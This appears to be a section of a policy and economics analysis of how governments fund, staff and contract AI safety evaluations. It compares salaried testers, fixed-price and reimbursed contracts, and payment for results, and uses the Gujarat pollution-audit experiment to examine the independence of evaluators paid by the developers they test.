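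This makes simple comparisons between organisations misleading. In the table, the tester with the largest bonus works least, although a larger bonus would make each tester work harder. Besley and Ghatak cite studies finding that for-profit American hospitals relied more on bonuses for managers than nonprofit ones did. That finding fits the theory, but doesn't show how hard anyone worked.

Motivation alone won't keep a tester in public service if private pay is high enough. The third tester's expected satisfaction exceeds the cost of her effort by $80,000. If a company offers her a job worth $125,000 more than her public salary, after allowing for the effort the job takes, the agency has to promise her a $100,000 bonus for success, and she will leave if its pay rules forbid that.

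Politicians can also change the mission. Staff who joined for the old mission then lose motivation, and output falls until people who believe in the new one replace them. This is how Besley and Ghatak interpret the fall in motivation in British public services under Margaret Thatcher.

Finally, motivated staff may resist new methods. Suppose cheaper automated tests would raise the value of a successful evaluation to the agency from $400,000 to $500,000, but the third tester thinks these tests are shallow, so its value to her falls to $200,000. Even with the best bonus, the agency's expected gain drops from $160,000 to $122,500, so it does better to keep the old tests. Whether the public also does better depends on whether she is right about the new ones.

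### The US centre's budget and independence

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has a small budget for salaries and all its other costs. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Members of the House note in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) that this came out of $55 million for AI research at its parent institute, NIST. The centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* therefore puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million.

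Officials and lawmakers have proposed very different increases:

| Amount per year | Status |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363, a House bill that would give the centre a basis in law |
| $28 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $100 million | An amendment that Representative Jay Obernolte withdrew |

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presents the request as an increase of $17 million on a base of $11 million. Added to the $10 million appropriation, the same increase would give $27 million. The administration is requesting this increase for the centre while proposing to cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by about 14%.

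Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need close to $100 million, but told colleagues that nobody could yet know the exact figure. Transformer's sources say a House rule capped the bill at $20 million. The bill would only authorise the spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

The centre's appropriations from October 2023 to May 2026 come to about $26 million, or at most about $650,000 for each of the 40 or more evaluations it had completed by then. The average cost was probably lower, because the centre also works on standards and guidance. Outsiders can't judge whether this was good value, since the evaluations may have ranged from a quick check to months of work.

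They have had even less information since June, when the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. This also weakens its staff's incentive to test well. A salaried tester gets no bonus for good work, but she can earn a reputation if other experts read her reports, and those experts can point out weak tests. Without publication, quality depends more on her own motivation and on managers who can recognise good work.

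The centre's leadership has been unstable. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now doubles as acting director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices. They would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

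In an Associated Press story in November, two former officials said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others expect the closer connection to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Salaried testers don't have to please a customer, but they may still want to please whoever can dismiss or reassign them.

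The centre's mission has also changed since it was the AI Safety Institute. Gates and Szakal now say that the extra money would accelerate American AI and its dominance over foreign competitors, as well as pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats. If Besley and Ghatak are right, some of the original staff will find the work less rewarding than before. Some staff have left, but this is weak evidence because they may have left for better pay.

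### British budgets and European pay

Britain's AISI also pays salaries, but from a much larger budget. ABC News says the American centre's $10 million is about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer, which adds the loan to the American total, says AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both comparisons suggest a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. AISI's lead in money is larger than its lead in staff, so it can spend more per employee on computing, outside contracts and pay.

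AISI also has more published results. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's reports on its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that the American centre found. But the developers wrote those reports and may have left out findings from classified tests.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, compare what different employers pay technical specialists:

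| Employer | Base pay per year |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AISI | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR, a nonprofit evaluator | $200,000–$340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000–$422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

The company figures come partly from salary websites and leave out shares, which can be worth a lot. Taxes and living costs also differ between cities. Even so, a specialist at the top of the AI Office's pay range gives up at least $132,000 a year by not joining one of these companies, compared with $66,000 at the top of AISI's range. The AI Office therefore needs recruits who care much more about its mission.

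Besides low pay, the AI Office faces slow recruitment and pressure to balance hiring between member states, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. The office had 125 staff in late 2025, close to its target of 140, but most of its six units don't enforce the rules on advanced models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. The office also lacks a clear plan for obtaining computing power, whereas AISI has priority access to national supercomputers.

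In July Kratsios told a House committee that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty". A specialist who gives up $130,000 a year for two years loses $260,000, far less than she would over a whole career. But the centre would have to keep training replacements.

### Access without a purchase

Salaries pay for the testers but not for access to the models. The American centre gets access free under voluntary agreements with developers. Edwards (2026) explains in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the three agreements signed in May 2026 grew out of earlier partnerships, which the parties renegotiated to fit the administration's priorities. The new agreements also cover testing after release and in classified settings, and let evaluators from other agencies take part.

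A developer that gives government staff access to its model may need its engineers to prepare a version with weaker safeguards and answer questions, and waiting for results can delay a release. In return, the developer gets free expert testing and better relations with a government that is also a customer.

Suppose that one more week of testing would cost a developer $300,000 in delay, give it findings worth $100,000 and bring the public another $2 million of benefit. The developer would lose $200,000 overall, so it would agree only if it valued each dollar of public benefit at ten cents or more. If the government paid the developer $200,000 to cover the loss, it would get the extra week even if the developer placed no value on the public benefit, and the payment would be a tenth of what the week is worth to the public. Free access can therefore lead to too little testing even when both sides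 act in good faith.

The number of evaluations also depends on the centre's budget. If developers offer 20 models a year and the centre has the staff to test 12, more money would allow up to eight more evaluations. Beyond that, developers would have to offer more models. Models with downloadable weights are an exception, because anyone can test them without the developer's permission. They include many of the Chinese models that the administration wants the centre to analyse.

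No law requires developers to provide access or act on the results, and the government doesn't have to act on them either. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested one of the models a few days earlier, but that its findings apparently had little influence on the decision.

### Salaries, budgets or politics

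The American centre's limited output seems to come mostly from low budgets and politics rather than from paying salaries, since Britain pays its testers the same way and gets more published results. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that $15 million is too little for the centre's tasks. The halt to publication was a political decision, and officials could have stopped a contractor from publishing just as easily with a confidentiality clause. The comparison with Britain can't rule out that salaried testers in both countries work less hard than they could.

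A government that employs testers normally has to pay them on its own pay scale, but if it reimburses a contractor such as METR, it can cover much higher salaries. On a fixed budget, though, higher salaries mean fewer testers. If computing and overheads add $150,000 per tester, $10 million pays for 33 testers at $150,000 each, or 22 at $300,000. The smaller team gets more done only if each member achieves over 50% more than a member of the larger team would.

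### Work that changes as it goes

An agency that hires outside testers can either fix the price or repay their costs. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, studied this choice with a model based on private construction. A fixed price encourages the builder to save money, but if the design turns out to be incomplete, the two sides have to renegotiate, which is expensive. The buyer can reduce that risk by paying for a more detailed design.

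Suppose a fixed price would lead an evaluator to save $50,000, which the agency receives through a lower bid. A major change to the plan would cost $120,000 in delay and bargaining, because the agency can't easily replace the evaluator halfway through. If the agency reimburses costs instead, the two can easily agree on changes, because the evaluator recovers its costs either way.

Compared with repaying costs, the fixed price saves the agency $38,000 on average for a routine test with a 10% chance of a major change, but costs it $22,000 more for an unfamiliar test with a 60% chance. Spending $30,000 on a better specification might halve that 60% chance, but the fixed price would still cost the agency $16,000 more on average, including the specification.

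Bajari and Tadelis conclude that fixed prices suit simple projects and reimbursement suits complex ones. An earlier version of their paper, *Incentive versus Transaction Costs*, uses the same reasoning to conclude that in-house production suits more complex products. In AI testing, that would mean using salaried staff.

Contract changes can be costly even in routine work. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis estimate that adapting incomplete contracts accounts for about 10% of the winning bid on average in American highway paving. Paving is an old trade with detailed specifications, so the share could well be higher in AI testing. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis add that auctions stifle communication between buyers and sellers, so the buyer loses the contractor's advice on the design. An agency with few AI experts may badly need that advice.

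An agency can specify some tests of a new frontier model in advance, such as five attempts at each of 71 established tasks with a set token limit, and an evaluator can price them accurately. But neither can specify in advance how to investigate an ability that nobody expected. Testers may also find halfway through that the tasks are too easy, or that the token limit is cutting off runs that were about to succeed. The first evaluation of a much more capable model will probably involve a lot of this unplanned work. Reimbursement suits such work better because the evaluator can follow up a sign of danger without paying for the extra hours itself.

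The US regulation makes a similar distinction, although the executive order on fixed prices adds paperwork for anyone who wants to reimburse costs. Under the regulation, officials must use a firm fixed price when they can predict the risks reasonably well, and should consider one for part of a contract if it doesn't suit the whole. They should also avoid prolonged reimbursement once experience provides a basis for firmer prices. In AI testing, that experience goes out of date quickly, because the leading models may pass nearly all of a set of hacking tests by the time an agency knows exactly what the tests should cost.

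## Payment for results: what can be measured, and what is neglected

Under payment for results, at least part of the money depends on a measured outcome. An evaluator with a fixed price of $500,000 for a report gets the money once it delivers a report that meets the contract, whatever the report achieves. If paid for results, it might get $400,000 for the report and another $200,000 if a second team then tests the same model for a month and finds no serious flaw that the first team missed. An evaluator with an even chance of the bonus would still expect $500,000 on average, but it could improve its chances by testing more thoroughly.

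Few results in AI are as easy to measure as the speed of an aeroplane, which helped set the price the US Army paid the Wright brothers in 1909. Their contract promised a bonus of $2,500 for each mile per hour above 40. Officers with stopwatches measured 42.583, and the Army paid $25,000 for the aeroplane plus a $5,000 bonus (Bradsher, 2019, *The United States Army Buys Its First Aeroplane, 1909*).

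The traditional text of the US rules on incentive contracts, *Subpart 16.4*, mentions aircraft speed as a suitable measure. Under it, officials should be as specific as possible about test conditions and avoid exaggerating one characteristic at the expense of the whole product. Officials can instead grade the work afterwards and pay an award fee. A contractor they rate excellent earns at least 91% of the available fee, and one they rate satisfactory earns no more than half. A grade can reflect qualities that no formula measures, but only if the officials can recognise them.

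### Work that the measure leaves out

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained that rewards affect what people work on as well as how hard they work, so they can do harm when a job has several parts and the buyer can measure only some of them. Their main example is teachers' pay. If a school pays teachers according to pupils' scores in basic skills, the teachers have a reason to spend more time on those skills and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure.

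Their formula for the best reward, in simplified notation, is:

reward = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + risk term)

B₁ is the value to the buyer of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. k is the amount of unmeasured work the supplier drops for each extra unit of measured work. The risk term is larger when the measure is less accurate or the supplier dislikes risk more, and it is zero if the supplier doesn't mind risk.

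For example, an hour on a standard set of hacking tests might be worth $300 to the public, and an hour investigating odd behaviour that no test covers might be worth $500. If each extra hour of standard testing takes half an hour from the investigation (k = 0.5), the best reward for an evaluator that doesn't mind risk is $300 − 0.5 × $500 = $50 for an hour's worth of measured results. If it takes 36 minutes, the best reward is zero. Standard tests may instead give testers ideas that make the investigation easier, in which case k is negative and the best reward is above $300.

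Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that if the unmeasured work is essential, and the supplier finds an hour of it as tiring as an hour of measured work, the best contract is a fixed wage with no reward for results. Even a small reward for the measured work would lead the supplier to abandon the unmeasured work. The proof assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a reward and will divide it as the buyer asks. This is plausible for testers who care about their mission, but much less so for a company that cares only about profit.

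Some business practices fit the theory. Home renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common. Commercial construction contracts often do, and Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is because commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work. They acknowledge another possible reason: homeowners often change their plans, which would make any deadline meaningless. They also cite research showing that American electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents on commission, when individual sales were hard to measure.

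If the buyer can separate the tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured ones to one worker and the rest to another, with strong rewards only for the first. An agency could pay a contractor by results for running established tests and leave open-ended investigations to salaried staff. One drawback is that the person who notices something odd during a standard test is often the best person to investigate it.

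### Three ways to reward an evaluator

A government could pay an evaluator for the flaws it finds, the models it passes or the reports it delivers on time. Each basis for payment would lead the evaluator to neglect something different.

| Reward for | What the evaluator has a reason to do | What it has a reason to neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | Search for common flaws that are quick to find | Rare, serious flaws and records of failed searches |
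| Models passed | Use easy tests and grade generously | Anything that might fail a model |
| Reports on time | Plan carefully and write quickly | Signs of danger that appear late |

Paying an evaluator for each model it passes is the worst of the three because the evaluator loses money whenever it finds a serious problem. Few officials would write such a contract deliberately, but a government that wanted faster approvals might create much the same incentive by rewarding an evaluator for the number of models it cleared in a year.

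Rewarding punctuality can also be expensive, though less obviously. Suppose an evaluator will lose $50,000 if its report is late, and two days before the deadline it notices something that has a 5% chance of being a serious flaw. If finding that flaw would prevent $10 million of harm, investigating is worth $500,000 to the public on average, but the evaluator loses $50,000 if it delays the report to investigate.

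### Gaming the measure

Suppliers can also raise the measured figure without improving the result, which economists call gaming. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating.

Public job training is a subtler example. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, US states paid local training agencies bonuses based partly on how many trainees had jobs when they formally left the programme. Agencies had some freedom to choose the leaving date. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found in 2004 that agencies timed departures to increase their bonuses, for instance by keeping unemployed trainees enrolled after their training had ended. The two economists also found signs that this gaming made the programme less effective.

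An evaluator could manipulate dates in a similar way. If it had already earned the maximum bonus for flaws reported this quarter, it could wait three months to report the next flaw it found, and until then the developer wouldn't know to fix it.

### When the supplier may use a cheaper model

The buyer of a model service can grade the answers it receives. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) began a series of papers on how to base payment on those grades. It considers a supplier that has promised its best model but may secretly use a cheaper one. Even the best model sometimes fails, so a bad answer doesn't prove that the supplier cheated.

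Suppose the good model costs the supplier $10 per task and passes the buyer's test 80% of the time. The cheap model costs $2 and passes 60% of the time. The buyer pays t dollars for each pass and nothing for a failure.

- With the good model, the supplier's expected profit is 0.8t − 10.
- With the cheap model, it is 0.6t − 2.

The supplier has no reason to cheat if 0.2t is at least $8, so the payment for a pass, t, must be at least $40. At that minimum, the buyer pays an average of $32 for $10 of work, since the good model passes 80% of the time.

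The supplier's profit is as high as $22 because the supplier could earn the same amount by cheating. If the buyer could instead get the cheap model openly for $2, the contract would be worthwhile only if the good model's work were worth at least $30 more per task.

The payment for a pass equals the difference in cost divided by the difference in pass rates, so a test that separates the models better lowers the payment needed to encourage honesty. If the good model passes 95% of the time and the cheap one 35%, the payment falls to $8/0.6, or about $13.33. Grading tasks in batches also helps, because luck matters less over ten tasks than over one.

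| Basis of payment | Payment if passed | Average pay per task | Supplier's average profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, pass rates of 80% and 60% | $40 | $32 | $22 |
| One task, pass rates of 95% and 35% | $13.33 | $12.67 | $2.67 |
| Ten tasks together, at least 8 passes at 80% and 60% | $157 for the batch | $10.62 | $0.62 |

The figures for the batch assume that the supplier doesn't learn the results until the end. Otherwise, it could switch to the cheap model as soon as it had 8 passes or 3 failures.

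In this theory, the supplier never has to pay the buyer. Without that restriction, the buyer could pay $18 for each pass and charge the supplier $22 for each failure, paying only $10 on average. But a small supplier might not survive a run of bad luck on those terms, so it could refuse to bid.

Buyers rarely know a supplier's costs, but Saig and colleagues show that they can use an upper limit on the difference in cost instead. If the limit is $10 in the first example, the buyer pays $50 for a pass. That averages $40, although $32 would have been enough. In calculations with Meta's Code Llama models, not knowing the costs raised the payment by about 15% on two sets of programming problems. The easier set required the larger payments, because the models' pass rates on it were closer together.

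These calculations use recorded benchmark results from models that are now very old, and the researchers did not offer the contracts to real suppliers. The theory also requires the buyer to know how often each model passes. An agency could estimate this by testing the models itself, but it would have to test again whenever a developer released a new model.

### Optional second inspections

A more accurate test usually costs more to run. In the example above, it saves the buyer $19.33 per task, so it is worth using only if it costs less than that. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies buyers who run a cheap check first and pay for a thorough one only when the first result justifies it.

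The data came from three older OpenAI models' answers to 805 questions. The buyer could check for free whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, or run a costly comparison with a reference answer from GPT-4. Under the best contract for the buyer, it runs the comparison only on short answers and pays 47 cents for each one that beats the reference. It pays 3 cents for every long answer without running the comparison. One of the cheaper models tended to write longer answers than the best model, so paying much for length would have rewarded the wrong model.

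The buyer gained $1.00 per question on average, 14% more than under the best contract without a second inspection. That figure depends on the assumption that an answer better than the reference is worth $2.

The second set of calculations used 500 software repair tasks. The buyer ran two initial tests of the supplier's work and could then run eight more. When tests were cheap, the buyer's best policy was to run the extra tests if the work passed both initial ones. When tests were more expensive, it was to run them if the work failed both. Above a certain cost, it was best to skip the extra tests.

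Inspection can also use up everything the buyer would gain from a good model. If the model's work is worth $2 and costs the supplier $1, and the only informative inspection costs the buyer another $1, the buyer gains nothing.

A buyer could reduce inspection costs by inspecting tasks at random and paying more for each pass. Inspecting one task in ten and paying ten times as much for a pass would give the supplier the same incentive at a tenth of the inspection cost. If the buyer inspected only one task in a thousand, the payment for a pass would rise from $13.33 to $13,333. Saig and colleagues dismiss such extremes as impractical because they would exceed buyers' budgets and deter risk-averse suppliers. One limit they propose is that an inspection may reduce the payment but never increase it. This suits software, because closer inspection is more likely to reveal bugs than hidden merits.

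### Buyers who can leave at any time

Many AI services have no fixed end date. An agency that buys tokens without a minimum purchase, for example, can stop whenever it likes. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this freedom can undermine contracts that would otherwise work.

If an agency pays $40 for a pass, as in the first example, but needs only one good answer and stops when it gets it, the supplier receives $40 in total whichever model it uses. The good model takes 1.25 attempts on average, which cost $12.50, and the cheap one takes 1.67, which cost $3.33. The supplier therefore makes about $9 more by cheating and using the cheap model.

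A contract that pays only if every answer passes has the opposite weakness. If the agency ends the contract after the first failure, the supplier is never paid, so it has no reason to use anything better than the cheap model.

Velasevic and colleagues propose a single payment when the buyer leaves. The supplier earns it if its record is at least as likely to have come from the good model as from the cheap one. If the good model passes 80% of tasks and the cheap one passes 60%, the supplier needs at least 4 passes in 5 tasks, 8 in 10 or 15 in 20. The payment has to be large enough to deter cheating even if the buyer leaves at the moment that would make cheating most profitable.

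An honest supplier can still miss the standard by chance. If the buyer leaves after ten tasks, the good model has a 32% chance of passing fewer than 8. The buyer can relax the standard to make this less likely, but it must then offer a larger payment, because a cheating supplier would also meet it more often.

The researchers applied their method to results for Anthropic's Claude models on 50 programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of them and cost more than three times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 50%. Because the costs differed so much more than the success rates, a supplier would gain by secretly using the cheaper model if the buyer paid per success and stopped at the first one. In a separate test, a contract designed to deter the use of one cheap Claude model also deterred the use of any other on the list, although the theory does not guarantee this.

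The method assumes the buyer has enough bargaining power to set such terms, and it ignores competition between suppliers. GSA, which negotiates for the whole US government, probably has more bargaining power than most buyers. Governments also have a direct interest in this research, and Saig receives some funding from AISI's Alignment Project.

### Sharing the value of correct work

In these papers, only the supplier can cheat. But an employee who uses AI may also pass on bad work, especially if the employer measures how much AI each person uses. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contract, OutcomeShare, that gives the AI supplier and the employee each a share of the value of correct work and fines the employee for approving defective work.

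The fine should equal the damage divided by the chance that an audit catches the defect. If a defect costs the employer $1,000 and audits catch one in five, the fine should be $5,000. The employee then has as much reason to check the work as the employer wants.

Xu and colleagues simulated the effects on a company that uses AI for software work.

| Employees' use of AI, and form of payment | Correct deliveries per week | Defective deliveries per week | AI supplier's revenue | Company's profit | Employee's income |
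|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible, paid by token | 9.8 | 15.6 | $2 | −$5,429 | $2,400 |
| Economical, paid by token | 38.3 | 61.3 | $3 | −$14,746 | $2,400 |
| Economical, OutcomeShare | 19.4 | 2.9 | $535 | $275 | $3,443 |

Compared with economical use paid by token, OutcomeShare removed about 95% of the defects but also half of the correct work, because employees held back whatever they were unsure about. That trade is worthwhile when defects are expensive, but not when they are harmless and easy to correct.

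This is weak evidence about real workplaces. The employees were AI models playing roles, and the researchers told them to use AI heavily or economically instead of observing how they responded to pay. When the instructions stated only the goal, the gain in efficiency was small and uncertain. The company's profit of $275 depends on the assumed value of each task and could well have been a loss. On the hardest software tasks, economical employees succeeded 25% of the time, compared with about 40% for heavy users, because they sometimes accepted bad work too early. Public agencies would also struggle to use the fines, since few could charge an employee thousands of dollars for approving a faulty document.

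### The Pentagon's shared-savings pilot

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office began a pilot with Red Cell Partners, a firm that starts technology companies. According to FedScoop, the pilot pays AI vendors only for the costs they eliminate.

Red Cell Partners, which stands to gain from such contracts, argues for this form of payment in *Shared Savings*. The vendor bears the upfront cost and receives a percentage of the verified savings, or nothing if there are none. The paper gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, AI tools help officials write clearer requirements, so fewer losing bidders protest, and the department spends $9 million less on temporary contracts. With a 20% share, the vendor gets $1.8 million and the department keeps $7.2 million. In the second, a vendor takes over audit work that costs $62 million and does it for $24.8 million.

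The government runs little risk of paying for a tool that nobody uses. But a saving is the difference between what the government spent and what it would have spent without the tool, and nobody can observe the second figure. Suppose the department expected to spend $30 million and spent $21 million. Against that forecast, the vendor saved $9 million and earned a fee of $1.8 million. If spending would have fallen to $25 million anyway, the vendor saved only $4 million, and its fee was 45% of that. Vendors therefore have a reason to argue for a high forecast before they start, and to choose offices where costs are already falling.

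The vendor's share of the savings also affects which projects it will take on. A vendor that gets 20% won't spend $1 million on a tool unless it expects the tool to save the government more than $5 million, although the tool would be worth building for any saving above $1 million. A larger share makes more projects profitable for the vendor but leaves the government less of each saving.

Shared savings also reward cuts in quality that the department doesn't notice. A vendor that dropped $1 million worth of checks from an audit would earn $200,000 at a 20% share, regardless of what errors those checks would have caught. Under a fixed fee it would keep the whole $1 million, so shared savings give it less reason to cut quality or to find real savings. Red Cell Partners recommends independent verification, which would help confirm the savings, but showing that an audit costs less doesn't show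 that it is still as good.

### Results instead of tokens

Savan Kong's FedScoop opinion piece, which argues for buying results instead of tokens, cites a CNN report that a chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report, and aircraft were in the air before officials examined it closely. An agency that pays by token pays as much for a wrong answer as for a correct one of the same length.

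Kong also notes that the government mostly publishes figures on how much AI is used. The Pentagon's AI platform has about 1.7 million users, who have built more than 100,000 agents, but these figures don't measure how often the platform's answers were right. Kong found no agreement that prices access to a model by the results it produces.

The article acknowledges three difficulties with paying for results. First, results are hard to define. If the Air Force paid an AI vendor for each mechanical failure it predicted, the vendor would have a reason to flag too many parts, and mechanics would remove good ones. Second, vendors may grade their own work, in which case the government pays for favourable reports. Third, a maintenance tool may take months to improve the share of aircraft that are ready to fly, while the bill for tokens arrives every month, so officials under pressure will probably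 manage the bill instead.

Kong proposes naming the measure, the starting level and an independent measurer in the contract, and beginning with measures the military already tracks, such as aircraft readiness, repair times and missing spare parts. These are sensible choices, but they depend on much besides AI. If readiness rises from 60% to 64% at bases that use a tool, and from 60% to 63% at similar bases that don't, the tool has probably added about one percentage point. A contract that ignored the comparison would pay the vendor for all four points. If readiness fell for other reasons, the same contract might pay the vendor nothing even if the tool had helped.

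Late payment also favours large suppliers. A company that has to run a model for nine months before it earns anything needs enough cash to cover the cost, and a small company may have to borrow or not bid.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect the spread of such contracts to depend on competition. If a few developers come to dominate the market, only buyers with strong bargaining power will be able to insist on paying for results. Some sellers already recommend paying this way. Amazon's guidance for companies that use AI agents suggests paying a recruitment service a set amount for each successful candidate it screens and a further amount for each hire. The payment for screening is close to payment per unit, since the service could earn more by lowering its standards and passing more candidates. The payment per hire is closer to payment for a result, but it doesn't depend on how well the new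 employee does the job.

Payment for results, like the refunds discussed earlier, currently suits model services best when someone can check an answer quickly and cheaply, as with software that must pass a set of tests.

### Paying for harm that did not happen

Safety is the hardest result to measure because success often means that nothing happens. Savings show up in the accounts when a vendor cuts costs, but if an evaluator finds a flaw that terrorists would have used and the developer fixes it, there is no attack to count. A year without an attack may also mean that the model was safe all along, that other safeguards worked or that nobody tried.

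The formula for the cheaper model shows how expensive this problem can be. Suppose a careful evaluation costs $100,000 more than a superficial one and reduces the chance of a serious accident in the following year from 1% to 0.5%. If an accident would do $100 million of harm, the extra care prevents $500,000 of expected harm, five times its cost.

Suppose the government can't observe the care and pays the evaluator only if there is no accident. The chance of a year without one is 99.5% after a careful evaluation and 99% after a superficial one. For careful work to be worthwhile to the evaluator, the payment has to be at least $100,000/0.005, or $20 million. The government would almost always have to pay it, spending $19.9 million on average to get $500,000 worth of extra care.

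A penalty would cost the government far less. If evaluators had to pay $20 million after an accident, a careful one would expect to pay only $100,000 on average, which the government could add to the evaluator's fee. But $20 million is much more than the value of any European or British evaluation contract described earlier, and most evaluators would go bankrupt long before paying it in full. An evaluator that can lose at most $1 million has only a twentieth of the intended incentive.

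The government can get results more often by planting a known flaw in a test version of a model and paying the evaluator for finding it. If a careful evaluator had an 80% chance of success and a superficial one 40%, the payment would have to be $100,000/0.4, or $250,000, and the average cost would be $200,000. That is 1% of the cost of paying for a year without accidents, and the result is available within weeks. But this gives the evaluator a reason to concentrate on the kinds of flaw that officials know how to plant, and to neglect those that nobody has thought of yet.

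## Evaluators who depend on the developer they test

Besides the safety evaluations they buy, governments rely on some that developers commission. Developers publish some of the results, and an official who reads them needs to know what power the developer had over the evaluator.

A developer may pay the evaluator, choose it, supply the model and computing it needs, or decide what it can publish. A developer can have some of these powers without the others, though discussions of independence often merge them or consider only payment. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, and one paid by the developer may have a firm right to publish.

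Rules can also limit one of a developer's powers over evaluators without limiting the others. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that under the EU's code of practice, developers of models with systemic risks need to give outside evaluators free access. Free access lowers the evaluators' costs, but a developer can still pick evaluators it expects to be lenient.

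### A fair fee from a customer who may come back

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $500,000 for an evaluation, whatever the findings. The work costs $450,000, so the evaluator makes $50,000. The developer plans four more evaluations on the same terms, which would bring another $200,000 in profit. The evaluator has a 60% chance of getting that work if it describes a serious flaw bluntly and a 90% chance if it plays the flaw down. Describing the flaw bluntly therefore lowers its expected profit from future work by $60,000, which is more than it makes on the current job.

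A more generous fee makes the problem worse. At $550,000 per evaluation, the future work is worth $400,000 in profit, and honesty costs $120,000.

Concern for its reputation may keep the evaluator honest. If playing down the flaw has a 10% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the evaluator $1 million in profit from other customers, the expected loss of $100,000 exceeds the $60,000. But exposure is unlikely if nobody else tests the model or if the report stays confidential.

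Apollo Research, an evaluator that asks developers to pay market rates, describes its safeguards in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome, accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and excludes staff with a financial interest in the organisation under test. These rules remove any direct reward for a favourable result, but the developer can still decide whether to hire Apollo again.

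Credit ratings provide some evidence that repeat business matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one of which charged the companies while the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies probably had more business at stake.

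### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues ran a field experiment on the same problem. Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to send the state's pollution board a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

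These safeguards did not work well. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the board in 2009 and 2010 to test a new system. Of 473 factories in and around two cities, they randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

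- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

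Near the end of the second year, the researchers also rechecked factories under the old system and found widespread false reporting. Auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for dust in boiler smoke, but the rechecks showed that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of factories just below the limit, where a reading attracts little attention, compared with 19% in the rechecks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

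The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of factories as just below the dust limit, while the rechecks found 14% there.

Some audit firms, including 15 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. The same firm was less likely to report a reading as within the limit at factories under the new system than under the old one, so better auditors joining the new system can't alone explain the improvement.

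The new system also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions at factories in both groups and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mainly because waste water was cleaner. The change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. The overall estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

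The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the factory or disconnected its electricity in over 70% of cases. It did so in less than 10% of cases when a factory was slightly over the limit.

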